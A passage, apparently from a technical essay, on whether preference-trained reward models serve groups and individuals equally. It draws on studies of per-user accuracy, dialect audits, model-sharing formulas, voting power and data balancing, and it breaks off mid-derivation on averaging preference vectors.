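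People were more consistent (74%) when they had first called one response much better. By the same calculation, the floor for those comparisons is between 15% and 26%. The paper's own reward model was wrong on 27% of them, so its excess error could be anywhere from 1 to 12 points, though ten people are too few to say more. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists 44 similar inconsistencies in PRISM, in which the same person gave the same response scores 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers searched for differences of at least 15 points, so the list doesn't show how common such cases are.

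The error floor varies with the material because listeners disagree more about some recordings than others. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) reports how often individual listeners agree with the majority about which of two audio clips is better, for pairs with a clear majority. They agree 89% of the time on a dataset of recordings with obvious flaws and 76% of the time on a dataset of commercial synthetic speech. A model with 75% accuracy would be 14 points below the listeners' rate on the first dataset and about 1 point below it on the second.

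Some groups' ratings are probably harder to predict than others'. In a study of offensive language, *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024), a standard measure of agreement among raters was 0.155 for Republican men and 0.395 for Independent men. A model would presumably have more trouble predicting a typical Republican man's rating than a typical Independent man's, however much data Republican men supplied.

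### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts:

$$E_g = N_g + B_g + V_g$$

The noise $N_g$ is the floor. To define the other two parts, imagine training the same kind of model on many different samples of data. The bias $B_g$ is the error of the average prediction, measured against the best possible prediction. The variance $V_g$ is the error that arises because each sample gives a slightly different model. (With squared error the parts simply add up. With a plain count of mistakes, variance can lower a group's error, because a model whose average prediction is wrong will sometimes be right by luck.)

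More data of the same kind reduces variance, but it doesn't reduce noise or the bias of a model too rigid to fit both groups. In the answer-length example, the minority's error of 0.64 is all bias because one setting has to serve everybody, so adding a million more people in the same proportions wouldn't change it.

Chen and colleagues also prove that if two groups have different noise, a model can have equal expected error for both only if it gets more information or has more bias or variance than the best possible predictor. Any method that equalises their raw error without new information therefore adds avoidable error for at least one group.

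In their experiments, a model that used census data to predict whether people earned over $50,000 had an error 8.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. By one method of estimating noise, the lowest achievable error was 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women, so much of the gap may have been unavoidable. The model did worse for women by another measure, missing 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. This second gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but the researchers estimated that about 4 points would remain even with unlimited data. When a model predicted book ratings, its squared error was 0.36 for female authors and 0.22 for male authors. The researchers estimated that more reviews of books by the less represented gender could remove this gap.

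When researchers predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, a group's share of the data was a poor guide to its error. Error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3% of the data, while white patients made up 71%.

Excess error would be the natural thing to equalise, but it is hard to measure. As *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, the best possible predictor is usually unknown, so researchers often can't estimate noise or bias directly. With preference data, we could estimate a group's error floor by asking many of its members about the same comparison. That doesn't work when people rate answers to their own questions, as in PRISM.

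A more basic objection to excess error is that the floor depends on what information the model has about people. A group that splits 60/40 may consist of two subgroups, each with one consistent preference. The floor is then 40% for a model given only the prompt, and zero for a model also given the person's subgroup. Chen and colleagues describe noise as the effect of variables that nobody measured. A developer who subtracts the whole 40% is treating error that comes from not finding out what people want as if it were a fact about those people.

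### Differences between individual users

In *From Efficiency to Equity*, Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025) measured error for each person rather than each group, using three datasets that record who made each judgment. The largest is Pick-a-Pic, in which people choose between two AI-generated images. PickScore, a model trained on this data, correctly predicted 60% of the average user's choices, but its accuracy for individual users ranged from 0% to 100%.

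Much of that gap comes from tiny test sets, because a user with a single test comparison can only have an accuracy of 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis for users with more than 20 test comparisons. The figures below are for users whose choices were also in the training data.

| Measure of per-user accuracy | All users | Users with more than 20 test comparisons |
|---|---|---|
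| Average | 60.0% | 65.4% |
| Largest gap | 100 points | 92 points |
| Standard deviation | 29.3 points | 18.5 points |
| Gini coefficient | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Best-served fifth's total accuracy divided by worst-served fifth's | 8.1 | 2.4 |

Even 20 comparisons leave a lot of room for luck. If 100 users all had a true accuracy of 65% and 20 comparisons each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points and a gap of about 50. Taking that much chance variation out of the observed standard deviation leaves about 15 points, assuming that a user's comparisons are independent. So the model does seem to serve some people much better than others, but the 100-point gap is no evidence of it. (The Gini coefficients are about half what the averages and standard deviations would normally imply, so they are safer for comparing columns than for comparing with other studies.)

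Whether users had supplied training data made little difference to how accurate the model was for them. Among users with more than 20 test comparisons, accuracy was 65.4% for those in the training data and 64.2% for those who weren't. Gowaikar and colleagues also saw no clear relationship between how much data a user had supplied and the model's accuracy for that user.

The second dataset consists of street views of Montreal. Twenty-two people, chosen to include underrepresented groups, made 19,990 comparisons on 35 criteria, such as how welcoming a place looked. Accuracy was nearly equal across users, with a largest gap of about 7 points and a standard deviation of about 2. With roughly 900 comparisons per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of at least 1.7. But average accuracy was only 50% to 52%, hardly better than guessing. Accuracy was nearly equal mainly because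 the model had learned little about anyone. Inequality was higher on the criteria the model predicted best. Three ways of rescaling people's scores and two changes to training made no clear difference to the gap.

The third dataset, Jester, is useful because everyone supplied the same amount of data. Gowaikar and colleagues picked 1,000 users who had rated all 100 jokes, and trained a model to predict the ratings from a joke's text. After they rescaled each person's ratings to the same range, the worst-served fifth of users had 4.8 times the total squared error of the best-served fifth. They attribute this to differences in how people rate the jokes. They deliberately chose users with very different ratings, so error would probably be less unequal in a random sample.

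Some of the inequality may be unrelated to how well the model has learned people's tastes. Ann and Ben, from the earlier example, both use the full range of scores, but Ann scores every output 0 or 1, while Ben scores eight outputs in ten 0.5 and the rest 0 or 1. A model that has learned nothing about either of them and always predicts 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 for Ann and 0.05 for Ben. This fivefold difference is about the same as the one on Jester, and it arises only because Ben uses the middle of the scale. In the Montreal data too, accuracy tended to be higher for people whose scores clustered around the middle.

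Another rescaling method, Mehestan, uses other people's scores to set a common scale. It cut the ratio between the fifths from 4.8 to 2.8 and the Gini coefficient from 0.14 to 0.10, but average squared error rose from 0.26 to 0.89 and the largest gap from 0.78 to 2.19. Gowaikar and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between equality and performance, but rescaling also changes the numbers the model predicts. If Mehestan spreads the ratings over a wider range, squared errors and gaps will rise even if the predictions are just as good. The Gini coefficient is the better comparison here because a uniform change of scale doesn't affect it.

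As training went on, average error on Jester fell while the Gini coefficient rose. This can happen even if everyone benefits. For example, if two users' errors fall from 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.1 and 0.3, the Gini coefficient rises. But the highest error of any user on Jester also rose, so the model served at least one user worse than before.

### Emulated electorates

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) tested how well Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B could tell from profiles of real American voters how each had voted. It used survey data from the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, with between 1,978 and 5,141 voters per election. It measured a group's error as the difference between the group's predicted and reported vote shares. A model can get 15% of a group's votes wrong and still have no error by this measure, if it makes as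 many mistakes in one direction as in the other.

For 2020, both models got about 85% of individual votes right and missed the overall Democratic share by only 3.1 points (Claude) and 1.4 points (Llama). For Native American voters, however, both overestimated the Democratic share by about 14 points, an estimate based on 89 people. The errors for men were more consistent across the three elections, with Claude underestimating their Democratic share by 8.5, 9.4 and 10.6 points. In all three, both models predicted a gap between men and women at least twice as large as the real one.

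Asking the same question five times and taking the majority answer didn't help, because the models usually repeated their mistakes. An instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community made things worse in some cases, and in 2020 it raised Claude's error for Native American voters from 12 points to 26. Removing a label from the profiles had mixed effects on the errors of the groups it defines:

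| Label removed | Claude: largest group error | Claude: average group error | Llama: largest group error | Llama: average group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −42% | −25% | −22% | −39% |
| Education | −64% | −57% | +15% | −4% |
| Race | +49% | +42% | −9% | +41% |

When Qi and colleagues split racial groups by gender, Claude's largest group error rose to between 14 and 18 points. Smaller groups give noisier estimates, so some increase was likely anyway. To find out how much of an increase to expect from smaller groups alone, they shuffled the gender labels at random 1,000 times and recalculated the largest error each time. The real split gave a significantly larger error than the shuffled ones in 2012 and 2016, but not in 2020. Reports of worst-group error across many small groups should include a similar test.

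### Audits of reward models

Most audits of reward models by demographic group don't measure how accurately the models predict each group's choices. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compared the average scores that reward models gave to text associated with eight social groups. For every model, it found significant differences in at least 23 of the 28 pairs of groups. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that the race and gender of the people in an image predict the scores of image reward models. These problems are potentially serious, but a model could give all groups the same average score and still predict one group's choices badly.

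*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of 17 reward models on a standard set of comparisons and on a version translated into African American Language using rules. Every model was less accurate on the translated text, by 4 points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The translated comparisons kept the original labels for which output was better, so the results don't measure how well the models match the preferences of people who speak the dialect.

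The evidence that reward models score the dialect itself lower is less consistent. All 17 models scored mainstream English higher than the machine translations. With pairs written by people, six scored the mainstream version significantly higher and nine scored the African American version significantly higher. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested ten reward models on reasoning problems written in both dialects, with the same answer for both versions. Eight scored one dialect significantly higher than the other, but on average they scored mainstream English higher for algorithm problems and African American English higher for logic and planning, and the effects were small.

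An earlier audit by the same researcher, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), comes closer to measuring whose preferences the models match. It converted the scores that seven reward models gave to possible survey answers into a distribution of opinions for each model, then rated how well each distribution matched real people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. On PRISM, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 for the worst model to 0.93 for the best, and the choice of model mattered more than the choice of group. But on American opinion surveys, the order of groups from best to worst matched was mostly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, and the models matched Southerners with less formal education best. If all developers used models like these, the same groups would tend to be matched worst each time.

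### Whether labels pick out real preference groups

An audit by race or gender will reveal unequal treatment of preferences only if those groups have different preferences. *GRASP* (2023) proposes testing this by dividing the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with outsiders. A ratio below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders than with each other. Using this ratio, *D3CODE* (2024) found that people from the same region of the world generally agreed more with each other than with outsiders about what is offensive.

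Within a single dataset, though, demographic labels often explain very little of the variation in people's judgments. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared individuals' judgments of sentiment with the combined label. Average agreement was 0.42 for white annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a significant difference, but the standard deviation within each group was about 0.26. The reported test statistic implies that race explained about 0.3% of the variation in agreement. In PRISM, Raj tested six characteristics, including age, education and politics, and found that only gender had a reliable effect on how people used the rating scale. Gender explained 1.8% of the variation in how high their scores were. *HumT DumT* (2025) found no significant differences by race, gender or age in how much PRISM participants preferred a less human-like tone.

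Because these effects are small, an audit by group can miss most of the inequality between people. If accuracy varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 15 points, as it seems to on Pick-a-Pic, and a label explains 2% of the variance, the standard deviation between group averages is only about 2 points. A developer could equalise error across the label's groups and still leave nearly all of the inequality between individuals.

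Labels matter much more on some subjects. When Qi and colleagues removed race from the voter profiles, Claude's prediction of Black voters' Democratic share went from within 1 point of the true figure to 18.5 points too low. The rest of the profile could not make up for the missing label. But language models also tend to exaggerate the importance of labels. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' actual attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the answers language models give when simulating them. A developer who used simulated people to check for equal error would therefore find groups far more uniform than the real ones.

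A person's past choices usually predict their preferences better than demographic labels do. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that language models could learn to predict individual annotators reasonably well from examples, but did not learn patterns from demographic attributes that carried over to new people. This supports measuring error person by person, or grouping people by their choices. But it takes about 250 test comparisons to bring the chance variation in one person's measured accuracy down to 3 points, and the median annotator in the five-country dataset described earlier completed 67 comparisons in all.

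## When does equal influence lead to equal error?

Equal influence leads to equal error when the groups are interchangeable, meaning that we have no reason in advance to expect one group's preferences to be more unusual or harder to learn than another's. Versions of this condition appear in research on shared models, voting power and training data, but real groups often don't meet it.

### Data holders who share a model

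*Fairness in model-sharing games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2023) studies organisations, such as hospitals, that each hold some data and could train a model together. Holder $j$ has $n_j$ samples and wants to estimate its own true average. The noise, $\mu$, is how much samples vary around their holder's true average, and the dissimilarity, $\sigma^2$, is the variance of the true averages across holders. For preference data, we can think of a holder as a group, a sample as one member's answer, and the true average as what the group wants on the whole.

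The usual shared model is the plain average of all the samples, so a holder's weight is its share of the data. With $N$ samples in total, holder $j$'s expected squared error is

$$\text{err}_j = \frac{\mu}{N} + \sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_{i\neq j} n_i^2 + \left(\sum_{i\neq j} n_i\right)^2}{N^2}$$

The first term is the error from having too little data, and it is the same for everyone because they share one estimate. The second term arises because the other holders want something different. It is smaller for holders with more data, but it doesn't shrink if everyone collects more data in the same proportions.

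Suppose one holder has 80 samples and another has 20, the noise is 10 and the dissimilarity is 1. The first term of the error is 0.1 for both. The second is 0.08 for the larger holder and 1.28 for the smaller one, so their total errors are 0.18 and 1.38.

The same paper gives a more general formula, for a model that gives each holder $i$ a weight $w_i$, where the weights sum to 1:

$$\text{err}_j = \mu \sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{n_i} + \sigma^2\left[\sum_{i\neq j} w_i^2 + \Big(\sum_{i\neq j} w_i\Big)^2\right]$$

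Donahue and Kleinberg use this formula for models personalised to each holder. Applying it to a single model with equal weights is an extension of their work, not one of their results, but the algebra is short. Because the weights sum to 1, the expression in square brackets equals $1 + \sum_i w_i^2 - 2w_j$. Only the last part depends on which holder we are looking at, so the gap between any two holders is

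$$\text{err}_j - \text{err}_k = 2\sigma^2 (w_k - w_j)$$

If the holders differ at all, their expected errors are equal exactly when their weights are equal. With $M$ holders at a weight of $1/M$ each, everyone's expected error is

$$\frac{\mu}{M^2}\sum_i \frac{1}{n_i} + \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)$$

For the holders with 80 and 20 samples, that is 0.156 + 0.5, or 0.656 each.

In this model, a holder's weight is also its responsiveness, because raising all its samples by 1 raises the estimate by $w_j$. Equal influence and equal error are therefore the same requirement if we count influence by group. If we instead give each person the same weight, the group weights return to 0.8 and 0.2, and the errors to 0.18 and 1.38.

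The formula measures the distance between the model and what a group wants on average, so it leaves out disagreement within the group. Equal weights therefore equalise excess error but not raw error, which also includes that disagreement.

### What sharing costs each holder

Equal weights more than triple the larger holder's error, from 0.18 to 0.656, and raise the average error per sample from 0.42 to 0.656. In this example, though, each holder would have a lower error if it trained alone, $\mu/n_j$, than with either version of the shared model.

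| Arrangement | Holder with 80 samples | Holder with 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| One model, weighted by data | 0.180 | 1.380 |
| One model, equal weights | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| A personalised model for each, with the best weights | 0.119 | 0.405 |

Sharing a model makes more sense when data is scarce. If the two holders have 8 and 2 samples, training alone gives them errors of 1.25 and 5. Weighting a shared model by the amount of data lowers these to 1.08 and 2.28. Weighting the holders equally gives both an error of 2.06, which is good for the smaller holder but worse than training alone for the larger one. If the larger holder can leave, it will, and the smaller one's error will return to 5. Equal influence is safer where nobody can leave, which is roughly the position of groups of chatbot users who cannot train their own models.

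Donahue and Kleinberg compare two standards of fairness for arrangements like these. Egalitarian fairness limits the ratio between any two holders' errors, and a limit of 1 means equal error. Under proportional fairness, error depends on the amount of data, so a holder with four times as much data should have about a quarter of the error. The choice between them depends on why the amounts of data differ. There is a case for equal error if a hospital has little data because it is poor, and for rewarding those who put in more effort if the hospital has as much money as the others but has done less to collect data.

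They prove that if the largest holder has at most $c\mu/\sigma^2$ samples, no holder's error is more than $2c+1$ times another's. The ratio is largest when one holder supplies nearly all the data. That holder's error is about $\mu/n$, while a holder that contributes almost nothing has the same error plus $2\sigma^2$ because it differs from the large holder. With 80 samples, a noise of 10 and a dissimilarity of 1, $c$ is 8 and the limit is 17, while the actual ratio is 7.7.

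I don't find this limit very reassuring for preference data, because it rises with the size of the dataset, reaching 1,601 at 8,000 samples. More data removes the error that all groups share but not the error that comes from the groups being different, so the ratio between their errors can grow even if nobody treats the smaller group worse.

More data from the larger holder can also raise the smaller holder's absolute error. In one of Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, a holder with 6 samples shares a model with a larger holder. As the larger holder's data grows from 20 samples to 40, the smaller holder's error rises from 1.57 to 1.73 and the larger holder's falls from 0.49 to 0.25. When the larger holder has 40 samples, both would do slightly better alone. This is consistent with another of their results, that under the usual weighting, the smaller holder's error is never worse than proportional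 if every holder gains from taking part.

The formulas are exact for estimating an average, and they carry over to linear regression when there are many more samples than input variables. Nobody has derived equally exact formulas for a neural reward model, so the numbers are best read as illustrating how weights relate to errors.

### Groups known to be unusual

In the model from *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2021), the equality is an average over possible groups. The model draws each holder's true average from the same distribution and assumes that no holder knows whether it is likely to be far from the others. Before anyone looks at the data, every holder has the same chance of being the one that differs most from the rest.

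The assumption is harmless with only two groups, because equal weights put the model halfway between them. With three or more, equal weights can produce unequal errors. For the groups that wanted 0, 1 and 10 paragraphs of explanation, equal weights and squared loss produce a setting of 3.67 and errors of 13.4, 7.1 and 40.1. If we didn't know which group wanted what, each would have an expected error of 20.2. Once we know, the error for the group that wants 10 is almost six times the error for the group that wants 1, although all three groups have a responsiveness of one third.

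Groups also stop being interchangeable when some are more alike than others. That is why splitting the 80% who want short answers into older and younger people left three groups with equal weights but unequal errors. Someone who knew only the number of groups would have wrongly predicted equal errors.

The same reasoning applies to individuals. If each person's tastes were drawn independently from one distribution, giving everyone the same weight would give everyone the same expected error, and no group would do systematically worse. Equal weight per person fails to equalise error between groups because group membership predicts what people want, which is also the reason for comparing the groups.

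### Voters and luck

A language model tuned hard toward a reward model mostly gives the output that the majority prefers, so a majority vote is a fair approximation of its behavior. In such a vote, the counterpart of low error is success, which is getting the result you voted for.

The political theorist Brian Barry divided success into luck and decisiveness. As quoted in *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005), he defined luck as your chance of getting your way if you do nothing, and decisiveness as how much that chance improves when you make an effort. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) turns these into exact probabilities for yes-or-no votes. A voter who gets the result they voted for is decisive if voting the other way would have changed it, and lucky if it would not. The probability of success is therefore always the sum of the probabilities of being decisive and being lucky.

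Banzhaf power is the probability of being decisive when every pattern of votes is equally likely, as if each voter tossed a fair coin. Under that assumption,

$$\text{success} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{Banzhaf power}$$

If your vote is decisive, the result always matches it. Otherwise, the other voters have already settled the result, and your coin toss matches it half the time.

With five voters and majority rule, you are decisive when the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of their 16 possible patterns. Everyone therefore has a power of 0.375 and a success of 0.6875. So equal power brings equal success, but in a large electorate that success is hardly better than a coin toss. With 1,001 voters, each has a power of about 0.025 and a success of about 0.513, nearly all of which is due to luck.

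Now suppose three of the five voters always agree with one another, the other two always agree with each other, and the two groups disagree on half of all questions. Everyone's Banzhaf power is still 0.375 because the rule hasn't changed, but the group of three wins every disputed question.

| | Banzhaf power | Actual chance of being decisive | Luck | Success on all questions | Success on disputed questions |
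|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent voters | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | – |
| Each of the three | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Each of the two | 0.375 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Average success has gone up, from 0.69 to 0.8, because people agree more often than they did when they voted at random. An evaluation that reported only the average would show an improvement. (Whether the two have a complaint, given that their votes count equally, is a moral question on which philosophers disagree.)

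*Success versus decisiveness* proves that the link between power and success holds for every voting rule only if all patterns of votes are equally likely. Equal success requires a weaker condition. If everyone always agreed, nobody would ever be decisive and everybody would always succeed, so the link would fail but success would still be equal. Under a rule that treats voters alike, it is enough for the voters to be interchangeable, so that a three-to-two split is as likely to put any one of them on the losing side as any other. Success can be equal even when voters tend to agree, as long as the same people don't keep voting together.

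Some evidence suggests that the connection extends beyond yes-or-no votes. Hoerner, Mayer and Napel (2025) found that the traditional power indices for such votes approximated success well in weighted committees, including when members rank several options. That is useful for choosing voting weights, but it doesn't help a group that we already know to be in a permanent minority.

### Rules that favour the status quo

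Equal power can also hide an advantage for people who prefer the status quo. *Success versus decisiveness* points out that under a unanimity rule, anyone who votes no is certain to succeed, while someone who votes yes needs everyone else to agree.

Less extreme rules have the same effect. Suppose a proposal needs four of five votes to pass. Every voter has a power of 0.25 if the others vote by coin toss, but a voter succeeds 31% of the time when voting yes and 94% of the time when voting no. If one group usually wants change and another usually doesn't, the two groups will succeed at very different rates even though their votes count equally.

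Tuning penalises the model for departing from the original language model's behaviour, which favours any group that already liked that behaviour. Measuring each group's weight in the reward model would miss this advantage, because it arises later, during tuning.

### Is a permanent majority lucky?

The political theorist Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's distinction, calls groups "systematically lucky" when they get what they want because of how society works, without having to act. Similarly, a small group whose tastes happen to match the majority's will have low error whatever its weight, so its low error isn't evidence of influence. Lukes and Haglund give an example in which Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do. That makes Mexico luckier, by Barry's definition, but not more powerful. We can distinguish luck from influence by measuring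 responsiveness, which is what would happen if the group's preferences changed.

Lukes and Haglund object to calling a lasting advantage luck. Winning a lottery once may be luck, they argue, but when outcomes match a group's interests year after year, something is keeping the arrangement in place, often a political choice. They point out that capitalist countries differ greatly in how they distribute income and welfare, which would be strange if the advantages of the well-off were a matter of fate. They think that calling such inequalities luck removes them from politics.

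The voting example gives their objection some support, because the line between power and luck shifts for reasons that have little to do with either. When three voters always beat two, each of the three is decisive on every disputed question. When four always beat one, none of the four is decisive, because the result would be the same if any one of them switched sides. Their perfect record then counts entirely as luck, though it would be odd to conclude that the majority lost its power by gaining a member.

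Lukes and Haglund also argue that power works before any vote, by shaping people's options and what they believe their interests are. The standard theory of voting power leaves this out. *Success versus decisiveness* notes that the theory assumes a committee that can only accept or reject an outsider's proposals. Annotators are in much the same position when they choose between two outputs that a developer has generated. Even with equal influence over the choice, they could have no influence over which outputs they are shown.

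### How much a group gains from its own data

In the examples so far, a group has high error because other people want something different. In a trained model, a group can also have high error because the model was trained on too few examples from that group. Adding more of the group's data can then reduce its error without making the model much worse for anyone else, and equal amounts of data from each group might be enough to equalise error.

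An early attempt to describe this was Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*. They proposed that a group's error depends on $n_g$, the number of examples from that group, and on $n$, the total number:

$$E_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

The first term shrinks as the group supplies more data, and the second shrinks as anyone does. The last is the error that no amount of data removes. (Here $\sigma_g^2$ measures how much a group depends on its own data, not dissimilarity.)

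If two groups have the same constants, equal data gives equal error. Suppose that the groups make up 80% and 20% of the population, that there are 100 examples in all, and that $\sigma_g^2$ and $p$ are both 1. These are the errors from the first term:

| Minority's share of the data | Majority's error | Minority's error | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (its share of the population) | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
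| 33% (lowest average error) | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.018 |
| 50% (equal error) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.020 |

Even a developer who cared only about average error would want more data from the minority than its share of the population, because the first few examples from a group improve the model the most. Here, equalizing error across groups gives an average error no higher than proportional sampling does. In the answer-length example, equal weights raised the average error by more than half. The results differ because, in the formula used here, data from other groups can only lower a group's error or leave it unchanged.

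Rolf and colleagues tested the formula on five datasets, using models that are small by today's standards. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, predicting book ratings and predicting who would complete an online course. The formula's constants often differed between groups, so equal data would not in general give equal error. In an image task, almost all of a group's error depended on its own data, but in the three tasks without images the total amount of data mattered more. In the Jester experiment described earlier, everyone supplied the same amount of data, but their errors were very unequal.

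A pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, half from each of two genres, was used to predict which mix of data would give the lowest error for the worse-served genre. For a new training set of the same size, the formula gave one genre no more than 4% of the data. On average, the predicted mixes led to lower worst-group error than equal or proportional shares, without raising average error. But the predictions were unstable. Across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for that genre in a training set of 40,000 ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

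Raising the weight of an under-represented group was a poor substitute for adding data. It helped most when the group had very few examples, and less once the mix of data was good. On the book reviews, it increased the losses.

The assumption that other people's data never hurts also failed on the skin-lesion data. Of the 16,965 training images, 7,401 came from one study, whose images all showed benign lesions. Leaving that study out raised performance on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

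### Why some groups gain and others don't

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to predict which groups would benefit from more of their own data. They fine-tuned a trained model on 11 equal-sized versions of a dataset, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They repeated this for many ways of dividing the data into two groups, such as by age, sex or the hospital procedure that produced an image. The tasks were reading chest X-rays, classifying skin lesions, detecting toxic comments and a simple test with handwritten digits. Most results are averages over nine runs.

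For some groups, their share of the training data made no difference to accuracy. The chest X-ray model was as accurate for older patients when it was trained only on older patients as when it was trained on none. Share did matter for other groups. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data contained none of them. On the real datasets, the slope of accuracy against share ranged from 0 to 0.14, where 0.14 means that accuracy rises by 14 percentage points as the share goes from 0% to 100%.

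The usual explanations didn't account for which groups gained more. Groups that were rare in the original training data did not consistently gain more, nor did groups for which the model was initially less accurate. Differences in how common each answer was didn't explain the pattern either.

The difference between the model's internal representations of the two groups did predict it. Before a neural network gives its answer, it converts each input into a list of numbers. Alloula and colleagues compared these numbers for examples from the two groups that had the same correct answer, using a distance that runs from 0 (the two sets are indistinguishable) to 1 (they don't overlap). They prove that, under certain assumptions, if the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, changing the mix of data can change a group's accuracy by no more than $2\varepsilon$ plus the change in overall accuracy. If the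 distance is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, the group's accuracy can change by at most 4 percentage points.

In the digit experiment, the model had to tell whether red or green digits were odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to that task, and a model trained on one colour did just as well on the other. But a model needs to recognise a digit to know whether it is odd, and accuracy on digits below 5 fell sharply as their share of the data shrank. The distance between the model's internal representations of low and high digits was about twice the distance between those of red and green ones.

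The relationship held in larger models. When the researchers fine-tuned two medical models, each already trained on over a million images, the correlation between distance and sensitivity was between 0.60 and 0.95. Balancing the data by type of X-ray view or procedure raised accuracy by two or three points, but balancing by gender or race did little. Training a model to represent groups more similarly reduced the distance by about 13% and the slope from 0.01 to zero, which suggests that the distance plays a causal role, though the effect was tiny to start with.

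These tasks have correct answers that don't depend on who is asking, whereas two groups of annotators can prefer different outputs from the same pair. If both groups judge the same pairs, the model's internal numbers for those pairs are identical, so a comparison that ignored people's choices would find a distance of zero. That result would be badly misleading if the groups always disagree, because the mix of data then determines which group's preferences the model follows. Comparing the groups separately for each answer, as Alloula and colleagues do, would reveal the conflict, because the pairs where group 1 preferred the first output would not overlap with the pairs where group 2 did.

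Even done properly, the test shows that a group's share of the data matters, but not why. A group with unusual prompts can gain from more data with little harm to the others, but a group that disagrees with the majority about ordinary prompts gains only what the majority loses, unless the model has information about who is using it. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse results like theirs as an excuse not to collect data from marginalised groups. They also warn that finding no effect for a broad division, such as white and non-white, doesn't rule out effects for the groups within it.

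### Better models for bigger contributors

In federated learning, where clients train a model together by sending updates instead of raw data, some researchers reject both equal influence and equal error. The standard method already weights each client's update by the size of its dataset. The survey *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) describes contribution fairness, which goes further and requires that clients receive rewards in line with what they contributed. The reward may be money or a better version of the model. One method in the survey uses Shapley values to measure each client's contribution and personalises its updates accordingly. Another has clients bid for tasks and pays them according to their bids and reputations.

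The main argument for treating clients according to what they contribute is about incentives. Mukhtiar and colleagues argue that treating all clients equally, whatever they contribute, makes it harder to attract good ones. If data is expensive to collect and anyone can have the finished model, a company may well prefer to let others collect the data. Donahue and Kleinberg's hospital that spends more of its budget on data is in the same position, and can reasonably expect something in return.

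Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, reviewed 121 papers and found that these papers often treat clients as abstract units, ignoring the people they represent. They count 26 papers on contribution-based fairness, though elsewhere they put the share at almost a third of the total. Only one of the 26 ran experiments on data relevant to its intended application. Some contribution-based methods deliberately give a worse model to clients that contribute little. When the client is a hospital, a worse model harms its patients, who had no say in how much data the hospital collected.

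A low measured contribution doesn't always mean low effort, either. Taik and colleagues point out that a client whose data differs from the majority's can look like a poor contributor even if the data is good, and that a large dataset may be mostly repetition. The first problem would be worse with preference data, where a group can get a negative Shapley value just for disagreeing with the majority. The group would then get a worse model as a penalty for having preferences that the shared model already served badly.

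Treating clients equally doesn't solve this, because the people within each client can still be treated unequally. Suppose that five companies train a chatbot together, each with the same number of users, and that in every company 80% of users want short answers and 20% want long ones. The companies have equal influence over the model and the same average error, 0.16, so both standards are met across clients. But within each company, the error for users who want long answers is 0.64, sixteen times the error for users who want short ones.

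## What does a minority get when every person counts equally?

Equal weight per person doesn't guarantee a minority its share of the results. If 20% of people want something different from everyone else, the most common ways of combining preferences lead the model to side with them in less than 20% of disagreements, and sometimes in none. Other rules that also count each person once give every group its share, at least on average over many decisions.

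### Averaging people's preferences

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies a proposal for programming self-driving cars, in which researchers learn each person's moral preferences and average them. The method describes every option by a list of features, which for a chatbot's outputs might be detail and warmth. A person's preference vector lists the weights they put on the features, and the weighted sum of an option's features is its score for that person. Only the vector's direction affects how someone ranks options, so every vector can be scaled to length 1.

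Suppose there are two groups, everyone in a group has the same vector, and everyone reports it truthfully. The angle between the vectors measures how much the groups disagree. If the difference between two options is equally likely to point in any direction, the chance that two vectors rank a pair the same way is

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{\text{angle}}{180^\circ}$$

Groups at 90 degrees therefore agree on half of all pairs, and groups at 180 degrees agree on none.

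The average vector lies between the two groups' vectors. If it is 10 degrees from the majority's and 50 degrees from the minority's, the minority wins 10/60 of the disputed pairs. Feffer and colleagues found that this fraction is always below the minority's share of the population and falls as the groups move apart. For a minority of 20%, the average turns away from the majority's vector by an angle $\psi$, where

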